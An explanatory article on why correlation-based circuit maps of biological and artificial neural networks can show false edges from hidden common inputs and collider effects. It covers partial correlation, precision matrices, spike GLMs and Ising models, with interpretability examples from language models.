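# Correlation-based circuit maps of neural networks and the problem of hidden common inputs

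## What counts as a connection between two units

A correlation-based circuit map is a diagram of a biological or artificial neural network in which lines join units whose activity rises and falls together. Neuroscientists have drawn such maps from recordings of neurons for decades. More recently, researchers in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained AI models) have begun to draw them from the internal activity of language and vision models. In both fields, two units can be active together because one drives the other or because something else drives both. If nobody recorded this other source, it is a hidden common input, and the recordings may look the same either way.

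Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines the model's internal activity on this prompt and reports several groups of active features, including one labelled "Texas" and another labelled "say a capital". A feature is, roughly, a pattern of internal activity that stands for one concept; the exact definition comes below. Both groups are active on the same prompt and both help to produce the answer, but this does not show that one drives the other.

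The "Texas" and "say a capital" feature groups are active together when a question mentions a Texan city and asks for a capital, but apparently neither drives the other. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "Dallas", activity in the "Texas" group fell while the "say a capital" group hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for the word "capital", "say a capital" fell and "Texas" hardly changed. Someone who recorded only these two groups, over a large body of text with many such questions, could well find a strong association and wrongly draw a connection between them. The same method would also connect "Dallas" and "Texas", correctly, since suppressing "Dallas" reduced activity in "Texas".

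### The parts of a language model

A unit is a node of the map. In a brain, it is usually a neuron. An artificial network has several candidates, and understanding them requires some knowledge of the architecture.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call each token's running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have written. Attention layers alternate with multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention layer consists of attention heads, which operate in parallel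 and move information from one token's stream to another's. Information about "Dallas" can reach the end of the prompt this way, where the model has to produce its answer. An MLP layer works on each token separately. Each of its artificial neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and turns it into a single number, its activation.

Whatever a layer writes to the residual stream stays there until a later layer deletes it. Two units many layers apart can therefore both depend on something a third unit wrote in an early layer, and such shared input should be common in a transformer. Elhage and colleagues also point out that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about a hundred times as many neurons writing to the stream as the stream has dimensions.

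Crowding probably helps to explain why single neurons are often hard to interpret: many respond to several unrelated concepts, since a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons. This is the reason for working with features. A feature is a direction in a model's activations, usually found by a sparse autoencoder, that is meant to stand for one concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. In the notation of Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, it takes an activation vector $h$ and computes

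$$z = f(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, $\tilde{h}$ is the reconstruction of $h$, and the function $f$ keeps the entries of $z$ at or above zero. Training reduces the reconstruction error and, in many designs, also penalises the sum of the entries of $z$, which leaves most of them at exactly zero. The vector $z$ is often 32 or more times as long as $h$. A feature counts as active when its entry is above zero, which is the convention in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026). The features in the Dallas example come from a cross-layer transcoder, a close relative of the SAE. It predicts the outputs of MLP layers instead of reconstructing its input.

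Whether features are the right units is still open. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features, and they traced circuits through the neurons directly. The problem of common inputs is the same for either choice, so "unit" here covers biological neurons, artificial neurons, attention heads and features.

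An edge is a claimed connection between two units. A circuit is a set of units and edges that accounts for how a network carries out some task. Hanna and colleagues describe a feature circuit as a directed graph that runs from the model's input, through the features that causally matter, to its output. They weight each node by its total effect, which is how much setting that feature to zero changes the model's performance through all paths combined, and each edge by its direct effect, which is one unit's influence on the next along the immediate path only.

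### Three kinds of connectivity

Neuroscientists have standard terms for three meanings of "connection". In *Brain connectivity*, Sporns (2007) distinguishes structural connectivity, the physical wiring; functional connectivity, the statistical dependence between the activity of two units; and effective connectivity, the causal influence of one unit on another. Functional connectivity is not causal, though its name can mislead newcomers into thinking it is. It has no direction, because statistical dependence is symmetric, and researchers often compute it for every pair of units, whether or not they are physically connected. Effective connectivity has a direction, and may be strong one way and absent the other.

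The neurons AVE and AVA in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which both take part in backward movement, illustrate all three kinds of connection. AVE makes electrical and chemical contacts with AVA, so the pair has a structural connection. Their activities correlate, so they also have a functional connection. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports a response in the right-hand AVA neuron when the right-hand AVE neuron was activated with light, which is evidence of an effective connection.

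Such agreement is far from guaranteed. In the same experiments, stimulating a neuron called M3L produced activity in another, URYVL, although no synapse joins the two; the signal seems to travel by molecules that diffuse through the tissue. Conversely, a large fraction of the pairs with direct wiring showed no measurable propagation at all. (Randi and colleagues use the phrase "functional connections" for what Sporns would call effective ones. They say so, but a reader who goes from one paper to the other can easily miss it.)

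In a transformer, the structural connection lies in the weights. Because the residual stream is a sum, one can multiply the matrix through which an earlier layer writes to it, $W_O^1$, by the matrix through which a later layer reads from it, $W_I^2$. Elhage and colleagues call the product $W_I^2 W_O^1$ a virtual weight, which measures how much the later layer reads of what the earlier one wrote. Virtual weights exist for any two layers, so the existence of a path rules out very little. A functional connection is, for example, the correlation between the activations of two features over a sample of text. An effective connection is, for example, the effect that suppressing the "Dallas" feature has on the "Texas" feature.

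*A Path Already Walked*, a position paper on bringing the tools of network neuroscience into interpretability, draws the same correspondence. It also says that anyone making a claim about a transformer's graph should state what the nodes are, how effects become edges, and which prompts the graph comes from. The prompts are easy to overlook, but they matter because a functional edge depends on both the model and the text. Correlations can change when the prompts change, even if the weights stay the same.

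### What a correlation can mean

The correlation between two activations $x$ and $y$, over a set of recordings, is

$$r = \frac{\overline{xy} - \bar{x}\,\bar{y}}{s_x\, s_y},$$

where the bars stand for averages and $s_x$ and $s_y$ for standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two follow a straight line. Swapping $x$ and $y$ leaves it unchanged, so it can't by itself indicate a direction.

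A dependence between two variables that is not a fluke of a small sample must have a cause. Reichenbach's common cause principle, as *Empirical methods that provide physical descriptions of dynamic cellular processes* states it, allows three possibilities: the first variable causes the second, the second causes the first, or some other variable causes both.

- Intermediate cause, or chain: A → B → C. "Dallas" promotes "Texas", which promotes the features for saying "Austin".
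- Common cause, or fork: A ← B → C. A passage about state capitals switches on both "Texas" and "say a capital".
- Common effect, or collider: A → B ← C. "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin".

In a chain or a fork, A and C are associated, but the association disappears when B is held fixed, meaning that only cases with the same value of B are compared. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* sets out this rule and the opposite one for colliders, where A and C are independent until B is held fixed. Holding more units fixed is therefore not always safer, and researchers cannot hold B fixed if they did not record it.

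An edge is spurious when someone reads it as causal influence between two units but neither influences the other. A line between A and C in the fork is spurious. A line from A to C in the chain is not, because A has a nonzero total effect on C. But its direct effect is zero, so a reader who takes the line for a direct connection is mistaken.

Forks are common in language models because they arise from the text itself. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) notes that features often co-occur because their concepts appear together in the data. Clarke's *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* found clusters of features that fire together in GPT-2 Small, an early and much-studied model. The clusters were smaller and less common in wider sparse autoencoders, so some of the co-occurrence may reflect how finely an autoencoder divides concepts.

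What separates a fork from a real influence is an intervention. The experimenter sets a unit to a chosen value, regardless of what its inputs would have made it, and measures the others. The framework that *Description, prediction and causation* describes defines causality in just these terms, by the effect of a real or hypothetical intervention on an outcome. In the usual notation, correlation concerns $P(C \mid A = a)$, the distribution of C in the cases where A happened to equal $a$, whereas an intervention concerns $P(C \mid do(A = a))$, the distribution of C when someone forces A to equal $a$. In the fork the first varies with $a$ and the second does not. (On the same framework, leaving out an arrow is a claim too. It asserts that there is no direct effect.)

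In artificial networks, the usual intervention is ablation, which means replacing a unit's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input, and measuring what changes. Lindsey and colleagues went further in the Dallas experiments and set activations to a negative multiple of their original values. In biological neurons, the nearest equivalents are stimulating or silencing a cell.

### Edge claims and group claims

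An edge claim is that one unit influences another, while a group claim is that a set of units jointly matters for some behaviour. People easily confuse the two because a correlation map shows both edges and the clusters they form. An ablation tests only the claim about the effect it measures.

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They drew an edge between two SAE features in adjacent layers whenever their activations across the tokens of a prompt correlated above 0.9. They then discarded features that activate on many kinds of text and kept the connected clusters that remained. One cluster represented China and another represented Nigeria. When they ablated the China cluster and amplified the Nigeria cluster, the model answered a question about China as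 though it were about Nigeria. On questions about countries, such swaps succeeded 96% of the time on average, compared with 83% when they manipulated only the most influential feature for each concept.

This is good evidence for a group claim, but the experiments measured the model's answers. An edge claim requires testing whether suppressing a feature in one layer changes its partner in the next. The direction of the arrows in the map comes from the order of the layers, not from such a test. If every feature in the China cluster responded independently to the word "China" in the prompt, and none influenced any other, the features would still correlate, the cluster would still emerge, and ablating it would still disrupt the answer. The group claim would then be true, but every edge would be spurious. Conversely, one unit may drive another even though the pair has no effect on the behaviour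 under study.

### Why anyone uses correlation

Researchers start from correlations mainly because they are easy to compute. The formula for $r$ needs only averages, which a computer can update as it reads the data, so a single pass over the recordings yields the correlation for every pair of units. The autoencoders that Deng and colleagues used have 16,384 features per layer, which makes about 268 million pairs between one layer and the next, and none of these pairs needs a separate experiment.

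Ablation is slower than correlation. Hanna and colleagues estimate that zeroing each of $n$ active features in turn takes on the order of $n$ runs of the model per input. For a thousand active features and ten thousand prompts, that is about ten million runs, while recording the activations takes ten thousand. Methods based on gradients (the derivatives of the output with respect to the activations) estimate causal effects faster, though Hanna and colleagues consider these estimates lower in quality. Transcoders make it possible to compute exact direct effects if one treats the model's attention patterns as fixed. But both approaches require access to the weights, while correlation requires only a record of activity.

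Neuroscientists often have only recordings of a brain's activity. To test about two thirds of the neuron pairs in a worm's head, Randi and colleagues needed 113 animals, genetically modified so that light could activate their neurons, and stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes per animal. Neuroscientists who could not run such experiments have had a strong incentive to get more out of recordings by modelling the shared inputs that make unconnected neurons look connected. Interpretability researchers can borrow those models, and unlike most neuroscientists they can also switch off any unit and check the result. The remaining question is which corrections a correlation map needs before anyone can read it as a circuit.

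## How hidden inputs and wrong controls create false edges

The obvious correction to a correlation map is to hold other units fixed before deciding whether two of them are connected. Whether this helps depends on which units they are and whether anyone recorded them, and networks of three units are enough to show most of what can go wrong. In the examples below, a unit's activity is a weighted sum of the activities that drive it, plus noise of its own. The noise terms are independent, with mean zero and variance 1, and every weight is 1 except where another value appears. (An artificial network usually computes the same activations each time it reads the same text, so there the "noise" stands for everything else that varies from one token to the next.)

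### One driver behind two units

Suppose that C drives A and B, and that neither of these influences the other:

$$A = C + e_A, \qquad B = C + e_B.$$

A and B each have variance 2, half of it from C. Their covariance, the average product of their deviations from their means, is 1, because C is all they share. Their correlation is therefore $1/\sqrt{2 \cdot 2} = 0.5$. Someone who recorded only A and B would have no sign that a third unit caused it.

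With a recording of C, an analyst can subtract from A and B whatever C predicts about them. What remains is $e_A$ and $e_B$, which are independent, so the correlation falls to 0. This is a partial correlation: the linear correlation left between two units after removing the linear influence of a stated set of other units. For a single control it is

$$r_{AB \cdot C} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AC}\, r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AC}^2)(1 - r_{BC}^2)}}.$$

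Here $r_{AC}$ and $r_{BC}$ are both $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the numerator is $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$.

Plain correlation is still the standard in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks activity in brain regions through blood oxygen. In *Regularized partial correlation provides reliable functional connectivity estimates*, Peterson, Sanchez-Romero and colleagues (2025) say that plain correlation severely overestimates direct connections, and cite evidence that shared drivers have produced thousands of false connections in many fMRI studies. But partial correlation estimates vary more from one recording session to the next.

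The subtraction also works only as well as the recording of C. Suppose the analyst has only a noisy copy, $C' = C + e$, which correlates 0.5 with both A and B. The formula then gives $(0.5 - 0.25)/0.75 = 1/3$, so two thirds of the original correlation remains even though the analyst has "controlled for" the common cause. If the copy's noise has variance $s^2$, the leftover is $s^2/(1 + 2s^2)$, which is still 0.08 when the noise has a tenth of the signal's variance. Epidemiologists know this problem well. *Assessing causal relationships using genetic proxies for exposures* warns that even modest error in measuring a confounder (a common cause of the two variables under study) leaves bias. An SAE feature labelled "Texas" is presumably also a noisy copy of whatever the model represents about Texas, so the representation could still vary when the feature is held fixed.

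Another limit is that partial correlation removes only the linear influence of the controls. Many artificial units, including SAE features, have activations that can't go below zero. If A and B each respond to the positive part of C, $\max(0, C)$, and C follows a normal distribution, their correlation is 0.25. Removing the linear influence of a perfectly recorded C only reduces it to 0.08, because a straight line can't fit the bend at zero. In general, a partial correlation of zero means only that no linear association is left, although for jointly normal variables it also means that the two are independent given the controls.

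### Two causes of one unit

Now reverse the arrows. A and B are independent, and both drive C:

$$C = A + B + e_C.$$

The correlation between A and B is 0, as it should be. But C correlates $1/\sqrt{3}$ with each of them, so holding C fixed gives $(0 - 1/3)/(2/3) = -0.5$. Controlling for C has created a strong edge where there was none. The cases in which C equals 3 show why. On average, B is 1 in these cases. If A is also 3, A alone accounts for C, and the expected value of B drops to 0. If A is 0, it rises to 1.5.

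Epskamp and Fried (2016), in *A Tutorial on Regularized Partial Correlation Networks*, illustrate how controlling for a common effect can create a false edge. In their example, a student's grade on a test depends on the student's motivation and on how easy the test was. Motivation and easiness are unrelated. But if an unmotivated student gets an A, the test was probably easy, so among students with the same grade the two are negatively related. They suggest that an unexpected negative edge in a partial correlation network may indicate a common effect.

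Selecting data by an outcome has the same effect, even without computing a partial correlation. In the example with $C = A + B + e_C$, keeping only the cases where C is above its average gives A and B a correlation of about −0.27, if all the noise is normal. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* describes an experiment in which a subject succeeds only by both seeing a stimulus and responding in time. Correcting for success would then create a correlation between the visibility of the stimulus and activity in the motor cortex that has no bearing on how the brain handles vision. Interpretability researchers risk a similar error when they build a map only from prompts that the model answers correctly. "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote the answer "Austin", so restricting the sample to prompts that end in "Austin" could distort the correlation between them.

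The phrase "explaining away" is used for both removing a false edge and creating one. Neuroscientists generally use it for models that attribute a correlation to other recorded activity, as when holding a shared driver fixed reduces the correlation from 0.5 to 0. Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023) use it this way in *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*. In the literature on Bayesian networks, it means that when an effect is known, learning that one cause is present makes the other less likely, as in the student example. *Discordant attributes of structural and functional brain connectivity* uses this second meaning when it warns that partial correlation can induce a spurious connection that full correlation would not. Here, "explaining away" always means removing a correlation between two units by attributing it to an observed common cause. The collider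 effect is the dependence that appears between two independent causes when their common effect is held fixed.

Lepperød and colleagues add that explaining away makes sense as a strategy only when the recording includes most of the neurons. Even recording every neuron is not sufficient if the fitted model does not match the real dynamics. Das and Fiete found in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits* that, with such a mismatch, methods still tended to infer connections between strongly correlated but unconnected units.

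### The precision matrix

With more than three units, it is easier to compute all the partial correlations at once. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix, which has the variance of each unit on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. Its inverse, $K = \Sigma^{-1}$, is the precision matrix. The partial correlation between units $i$ and $j$, with every other recorded unit held fixed, is

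$$r_{ij \cdot \text{rest}} = -\frac{K_{ij}}{\sqrt{K_{ii} K_{jj}}}.$$

A zero in $K$ therefore marks an absent partial correlation. When C drives A and B, the covariance matrix has no zeros, but the precision matrix does. In the order A, B, C,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

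The zero in the first row means there is no edge between A and B. Inverting $\Sigma$ requires more observations than units, so mapping one layer with 16,384 features needs well over 16,384 tokens.

A nonzero entry is harder to read. Marrelec and Benali (2009), in *A Theoretical Investigation of the Relationship between Structural Equation Modeling*, and partial correlation, worked out every entry of $K$ for a linear network in which each unit has independent noise. Write $w_{ij}$ for the weight with which unit $j$ drives unit $i$. With unit noise variances, their result for two different units is

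$$K_{ij} = -w_{ij} - w_{ji} + \sum_{l \neq i,j} w_{li}\, w_{lj}.$$

The first two terms are the direct influences between the pair. The sum runs over every unit that both of them drive, so it represents the collider effect again. Marrelec and Benali examined a published model of five brain regions in which a visual area and the inferior frontal gyrus had no connection to each other but both drove a region of the parietal lobe. The model therefore implied a nonzero partial correlation between the visual area and the inferior frontal gyrus.

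That model contained only one such pair. In a transformer, shared targets should be common because many later units read from the same residual stream. Suppose that 100 independent units all drive one recorded target. With everything else held fixed, each pair among the 100 has a partial correlation of −0.5, which makes 4,950 false edges. If the units share nine targets instead of one, each partial correlation is −0.9. These correlations assume equal weights, and weaker weights would bring them closer to zero. Recording more units doesn't help, because it adds more common effects to hold fixed.

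### What hiding units does to the matrix

So far the matrix has covered every unit. Real recordings leave many out, and the consequence follows from a short calculation. Sort the units into an observed set O and a hidden set H, and split both matrices into the corresponding blocks. Since $K\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, two of its blocks give

$$K_{OO}\Sigma_{OO} + K_{OH}\Sigma_{HO} = I, \qquad K_{HO}\Sigma_{OO} + K_{HH}\Sigma_{HO} = 0.$$

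The second equation gives $\Sigma_{HO} = -K_{HH}^{-1} K_{HO} \Sigma_{OO}$. Putting this into the first shows that the matrix which inverts $\Sigma_{OO}$, the only covariance matrix the analyst can compute, is

$$\tilde{K}_{O} = K_{OO} - K_{OH} K_{HH}^{-1} K_{HO}.$$

The first term contains the entries between observed units that a complete recording would have given. The second term is added to the map because the other units were not recorded.

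In the network where C drives A and B, hiding C leaves $K_{OO}$ as the two-by-two identity matrix, with no edge. The block $K_{OH}$ is the column $(-1, -1)$ and $K_{HH}$ is 3, so

$$\tilde{K}_{O} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The partial correlation is $(1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5$, the false edge from the start, and it comes entirely from the second term. More data would only make the estimate of 0.5 more precise. (When C is instead a common effect of A and B, the second term cancels the entry in $K_{OO}$ exactly, and hiding C removes the false edge.)

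A hidden unit that drives many observed units puts an edge between every pair of them. If there is a single hidden unit, $K_{OH}$ is one column, and the second term multiplies that column by its transpose, so it has a nonzero entry for every pair of observed units with nonzero entries in the column. With several hidden units, the term is a sum of such patterns, so its rank (roughly, the number of independent patterns) is at most the number of hidden units. Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2010), in *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization*, point out that the observed precision matrix is therefore generally not sparse even when the true connections are, which makes standard methods that search it for zeros useless. They estimate the sparse and low-rank parts separately. Epskamp and Fried describe the same pattern in psychological networks, where an unmeasured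 common cause turns the variables it affects into a fully connected cluster. The China cluster in Gemma 2 2B may be an example.

The strength of these false edges depends on how many of the driven units the recording includes. If C drives $n$ recorded units equally, every pair still has a plain correlation of 0.5, but the partial correlation given all the others is only $1/n$. For $n = 3$ this is the 1/3 of the noisy copy, since the third unit is C plus noise. For $n = 100$ it is 0.01, because the other 98 units together are nearly as good as a recording of C. Partial correlation therefore works fairly well when a hidden driver reaches a large part of the recording. It works poorly when the driver reaches only two recorded units, because their partial correlation stays at 0.5 however many unrelated units the recording includes. *Bayesian Estimation of Conditional Independence Graphs Improves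 Functional Connectivity Estimates* notes more generally that in brain scans, regions missing from the analysis can leave spurious links between those that remain.

Neurons fire in spikes and respond nonlinearly, so the linear formula does not apply to them directly. Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions*, derived an approximate counterpart. The measured interaction from one neuron to another is the true one plus a correction for every directed path between them that runs through hidden neurons. In a simulated network of 1,000 neurons with a connection probability of 0.2, they computed the interactions an experimenter would measure among three of the neurons and found some where no direct connection existed. One purely excitatory connection appeared to excite at some delays and inhibit at others. The corrections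 are small in a large network if connection strengths shrink as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of neurons. They are as large as the true interactions if strengths shrink only as $1/\sqrt{N}$, which Brinkman and colleagues say recent experiments support.

Their correction covers hidden neurons that lie on a directed path between two recorded neurons. A hidden neuron that only drives both creates no directed path from one to the other. Its effect would appear in the shared noise, which their approximation leaves out. The extra interactions in their simulation are therefore indirect influences, not spurious edges.

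### Which units to hold fixed

The examples suggest holding fixed the common causes of a pair, but not their effects. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) gives the exact rule, which Pearl introduced as the back-door criterion. A set of controls is enough to estimate the total effect of A on B if it contains nothing downstream of A and blocks every path between them that begins with an arrow into A. A control blocks a path if it is the middle unit of a chain or fork on that path. A path that contains a collider is already blocked, unless the set includes the collider or something downstream of it.

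The short rule is not always enough, as the table shows. In every row, A has no direct effect on B, and Z is the unit the analyst considers holding fixed.

| Arrangement | Correlation of A and B | With Z held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Z drives A and B | 0.50 | 0 |
| Z drives A; hidden H drives A and B | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Hidden U drives A and Z; hidden V drives Z and B | 0 | −0.20 |
| The same, and Z also drives B | 0.27 | −0.20 |
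| A drives Z, which drives B | 0.58 | 0 |
| The same, and hidden U drives Z and B | 0.38 | −0.32 |

In the second row, Z is a cause of A but not of B. Holding Z fixed removes variation in A that is unrelated to B, so the hidden driver accounts for more of what is left, and the false edge grows. Cinelli and colleagues call this bias amplification. In the third row, Z is neither a cause nor an effect of either unit, and may well come before both, but it is a collider on the path through U and V. When Z also drives B, leaving Z out and holding it fixed both produce errors, which have opposite signs in this example. Resolving this would require a recording of U or V, or some outside knowledge of the strengths involved.

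Whether to control for an intermediate unit depends on whether the edge is meant to show a total effect or a direct one. In the fifth row, A has a real total effect on B, and holding Z fixed removes it, which is correct only if the edge is meant to show a direct effect. Circuit maps are usually meant to show direct effects, but controlling for the intermediate unit can still produce a wrong edge. In the last row, a hidden unit drives both the intermediate unit and B, so holding the intermediate unit fixed creates a negative edge between A and B through the collider effect.

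The same structure has misled epidemiologists. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with low birth weight the relationship is reversed. A plausible explanation, according to Cinelli and colleagues, is that a non-smoker's baby that is born small must be small for some other reason, such as a birth defect, and those reasons can be deadlier than smoking.

A map of partial correlations controls for every other unit when it compares a pair, so its controls will be right for some pairs and wrong for others. Transformers make it possible to choose better controls because the order of their layers is known. For a unit in layer 5 and another in layer 10, common causes can be in the input or in layers 1 to 4, and anything after layer 10 can only be an effect. If there are several tokens, their order also matters. Neuroscientists rarely have such an ordering,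 because most brain circuits contain loops.

However, a unit in layer 5 is an exact function of the earlier activations it takes as input. If an analyst held all of these fixed, the unit would not vary, and the analyst could not test its influence. The worked examples avoid this problem only because each unit has independent noise. In a real model, any variation that remains after applying the controls comes from inputs that the analyst left out or modelled badly, and those inputs may also drive the other unit.

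### Real edges with no correlation

Hidden inputs can also erase a true edge. Let A drive B with weight 1, while C drives A with weight 1 and B with weight −2:

$$A = C + e_A, \qquad B = A - 2C + e_B.$$

The direct influence contributes 2 to the covariance of A and B, and the opposing input from C contributes −2, so the correlation between A and B is 0. With C held fixed, the correlation is 0.71, but someone who did not record C would conclude that the units are unconnected. *Model-Free Reconstruction of Excitatory Neuronal Connectivity from Calcium Imaging Signals* notes that inference may miss both connections when a cell receives excitatory and inhibitory inputs simultaneously, which is partly why it reconstructs only excitatory connections.

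Controlling for the wrong variable can also hide a real connection. If A drives B and both drive C, all with weight 1, the plain correlation between A and B is 0.71, but the direct influence and the collider effect cancel in the formula for $K_{ij}$, and the partial correlation given C is 0. Marrelec and Benali consider such coincidences unlikely unless some constraint forces the weights into the right relation. Exact cancellation is improbable, but a map with a threshold also loses edges to approximate cancellation. In the earlier example, changing the weight from C to B from −2 to −1.8 raises the correlation to only 0.09. Constraints of this sort also exist. In the feedforward circuit that Brinkman and colleagues analyse, one neuron excites a second and also excites a third that inhibits the second, so the two paths oppose each other by design. A trained transformer may contain similar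 arrangements wherever a later layer deletes what an earlier one wrote.

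## Regression and pairwise models of recorded neurons

Partial correlation treats each moment of a recording separately and assumes that every influence is linear. But neurons fire in brief spikes, and a spike in one neuron can only affect another neuron later. Neuroscientists have therefore turned to models made for spikes. Like partial correlation, these models include the recorded common causes, so that what remains between two neurons should be their direct link. The fitted strength of that link is called the coupling.

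### Predicting spikes from earlier spikes

The usual choice is a generalised linear model (GLM), a regression that passes a weighted sum of predictors through a fixed nonlinear function. In the version for spikes, which *Probabilistic Encoding Models for Multivariate Neural Data* sets out, the firing rate of neuron $i$ at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_i(t) = \exp\Big(b_i + k_i \cdot s(t) + \sum_j J_{ij} \cdot h_j(t)\Big).$$

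Here $b_i$ is a constant, $s(t)$ is the recent stimulus and $h_j(t)$ lists the recent spikes of neuron $j$. The filters $k_i$ and $J_{ij}$ hold one weight for each value in those lists, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The term with $j = i$ covers the neuron's own history, such as the short pause after each spike. The number of spikes in a time step follows a Poisson distribution with that rate. Because of the exponential, each term multiplies the rate by the exponential of that term, so a coupling term of 0.7 roughly doubles it.

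The stimulus term accounts for correlations that arise because two neurons respond to the same stimulus, and the filters for the other neurons account for correlations caused by shared input from recorded neurons. The model also avoids most of the collider effect because it predicts each neuron's spikes using only spikes from earlier time steps. If A and B both drive C, the spikes they cause in C come later, so the model does not use them to predict the current spikes of A and B. This works only if the time steps are short enough to separate cause from effect and the filters reach far enough back in time.

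Pillow, Shlens and colleagues (2008) fitted this model to 27 ganglion cells, the output neurons of the retina, in *Spatio-temporal correlations and visual signalling in a complete neuronal population*. These were all the cells of two types in a patch of macaque retina, which they stimulated with a flickering random pattern. Seven minutes of spikes were enough to fit the model, with a penalty that removed couplings not needed to explain the data. Most of the remaining couplings were between near neighbours. In one example, a spike in a neighbouring cell of the same type briefly tripled a cell's firing rate.

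Pillow and colleagues then refitted the model without couplings. The two versions predicted each cell's average response about equally well, but only the coupled one reproduced the sharp peaks in the correlations between nearby cells, and it did so across all 351 pairs. The stimulus could not have produced those peaks, because they vanished when the researchers compared responses from different presentations of the same pattern. On new data, the coupled model gave 8% more information per spike, and decoding with it recovered 20% more information about the stimulus.

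The couplings are not an artefact of the stimulus, but they could still come from a hidden input. For neighbouring cells of the same type, the cross-correlation peaks at zero delay, meaning the two cells tend to fire together. Noise in a shared upstream cell would produce this synchrony. A GLM's coupling filters act only on earlier spikes, so they can't represent simultaneous firing directly, but with fine time steps a pair of brief couplings in both directions can imitate it. Pillow and colleagues say that a coupling need not be an anatomical connection and could reflect shared input noise. Their recorded population was complete for two cell types, but it did not include the cells that provide input to those types.

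### The Ising model

A coarser approach drops the order of events altogether. It divides the recording into short windows and notes only whether each neuron fired. The Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets, is a probability model of such on/off units with one bias per unit and one coupling per pair:

$$P(\sigma) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i \sigma_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} J_{ij}\, \sigma_i \sigma_j\Big).$$

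Each $\sigma_i$ is +1 if neuron $i$ fired and −1 if it was silent, $h_i$ is its bias, $J_{ij}$ is now a single number for each pair, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This distribution has the highest entropy of all those with the observed firing rates and pairwise correlations, so it adds no further structure.

In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, Schneidman, Berry and colleagues (2006) applied the Ising model to 40 ganglion cells from a salamander retina that was responding to films of natural scenes. Nine tenths of the pairwise correlations were weak, between −0.02 and 0.1, but ten cells fired in the same 20-millisecond window several times a minute. If the cells had been independent, this would have happened once every three weeks. For groups of ten cells, which have 1,024 possible firing patterns, an Ising model with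 55 parameters captured about 90% of the total correlation.

One of their examples shows explaining away. Cells A and B had a correlation of 0.11, near the top of the usual range, but a coupling of only −0.02. Both were strongly coupled to a third cell, C (0.52 for A and 0.70 for B). With the other cells held fixed, a spike in C multiplies the odds of a spike in A by about 8 and in B by about 16, while a spike in A changes the odds of a spike in B by less than a tenth. In another trio, two cells with a coupling of 0.13 had almost no correlation, because their links through the third cell offset the coupling.

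Fitting the model directly is hard because $Z$ is a sum over every possible pattern, about a trillion for 40 cells. Fortunately there is a way round it. Write the activity as $x_i = 0$ or 1 instead of ±1, with biases $b_i$ and couplings $W_{ij}$ to match (each $W_{ij}$ is four times $J_{ij}$). Now compare two patterns that differ only in unit $i$. Everything that does not involve $x_i$ cancels, including $Z$, which leaves

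$$\log \frac{P(x_i = 1 \mid \text{the rest})}{P(x_i = 0 \mid \text{the rest})} = b_i + \sum_{j \neq i} W_{ij}\, x_j.$$

The couplings of an Ising model can be estimated with an ordinary logistic regression of each unit on all the others. This gives two estimates of each coupling, one from each unit in the pair. *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (Lynn, 2025) shows that the regressions recover the couplings exactly when an Ising model generated the activity. This method saves enough computation to make the model feasible for thousands of units, including the features of a language model.

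Even correctly recovered couplings can differ from the wiring. Suppose that A and B are independent and each is active half the time. Both drive C, which fires with probability 0.1 when neither is active, 0.5 when one is and 0.9 when both are. An Ising model describes these three units perfectly, but its coupling between A and B is −1.02, although neither influences the other. This is the collider effect again, and the fit cannot remove it without time order. The retinal Ising models also had no term for the film, so their couplings mix any real interactions with the effects of a shared stimulus.

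### A benchmark with known wiring

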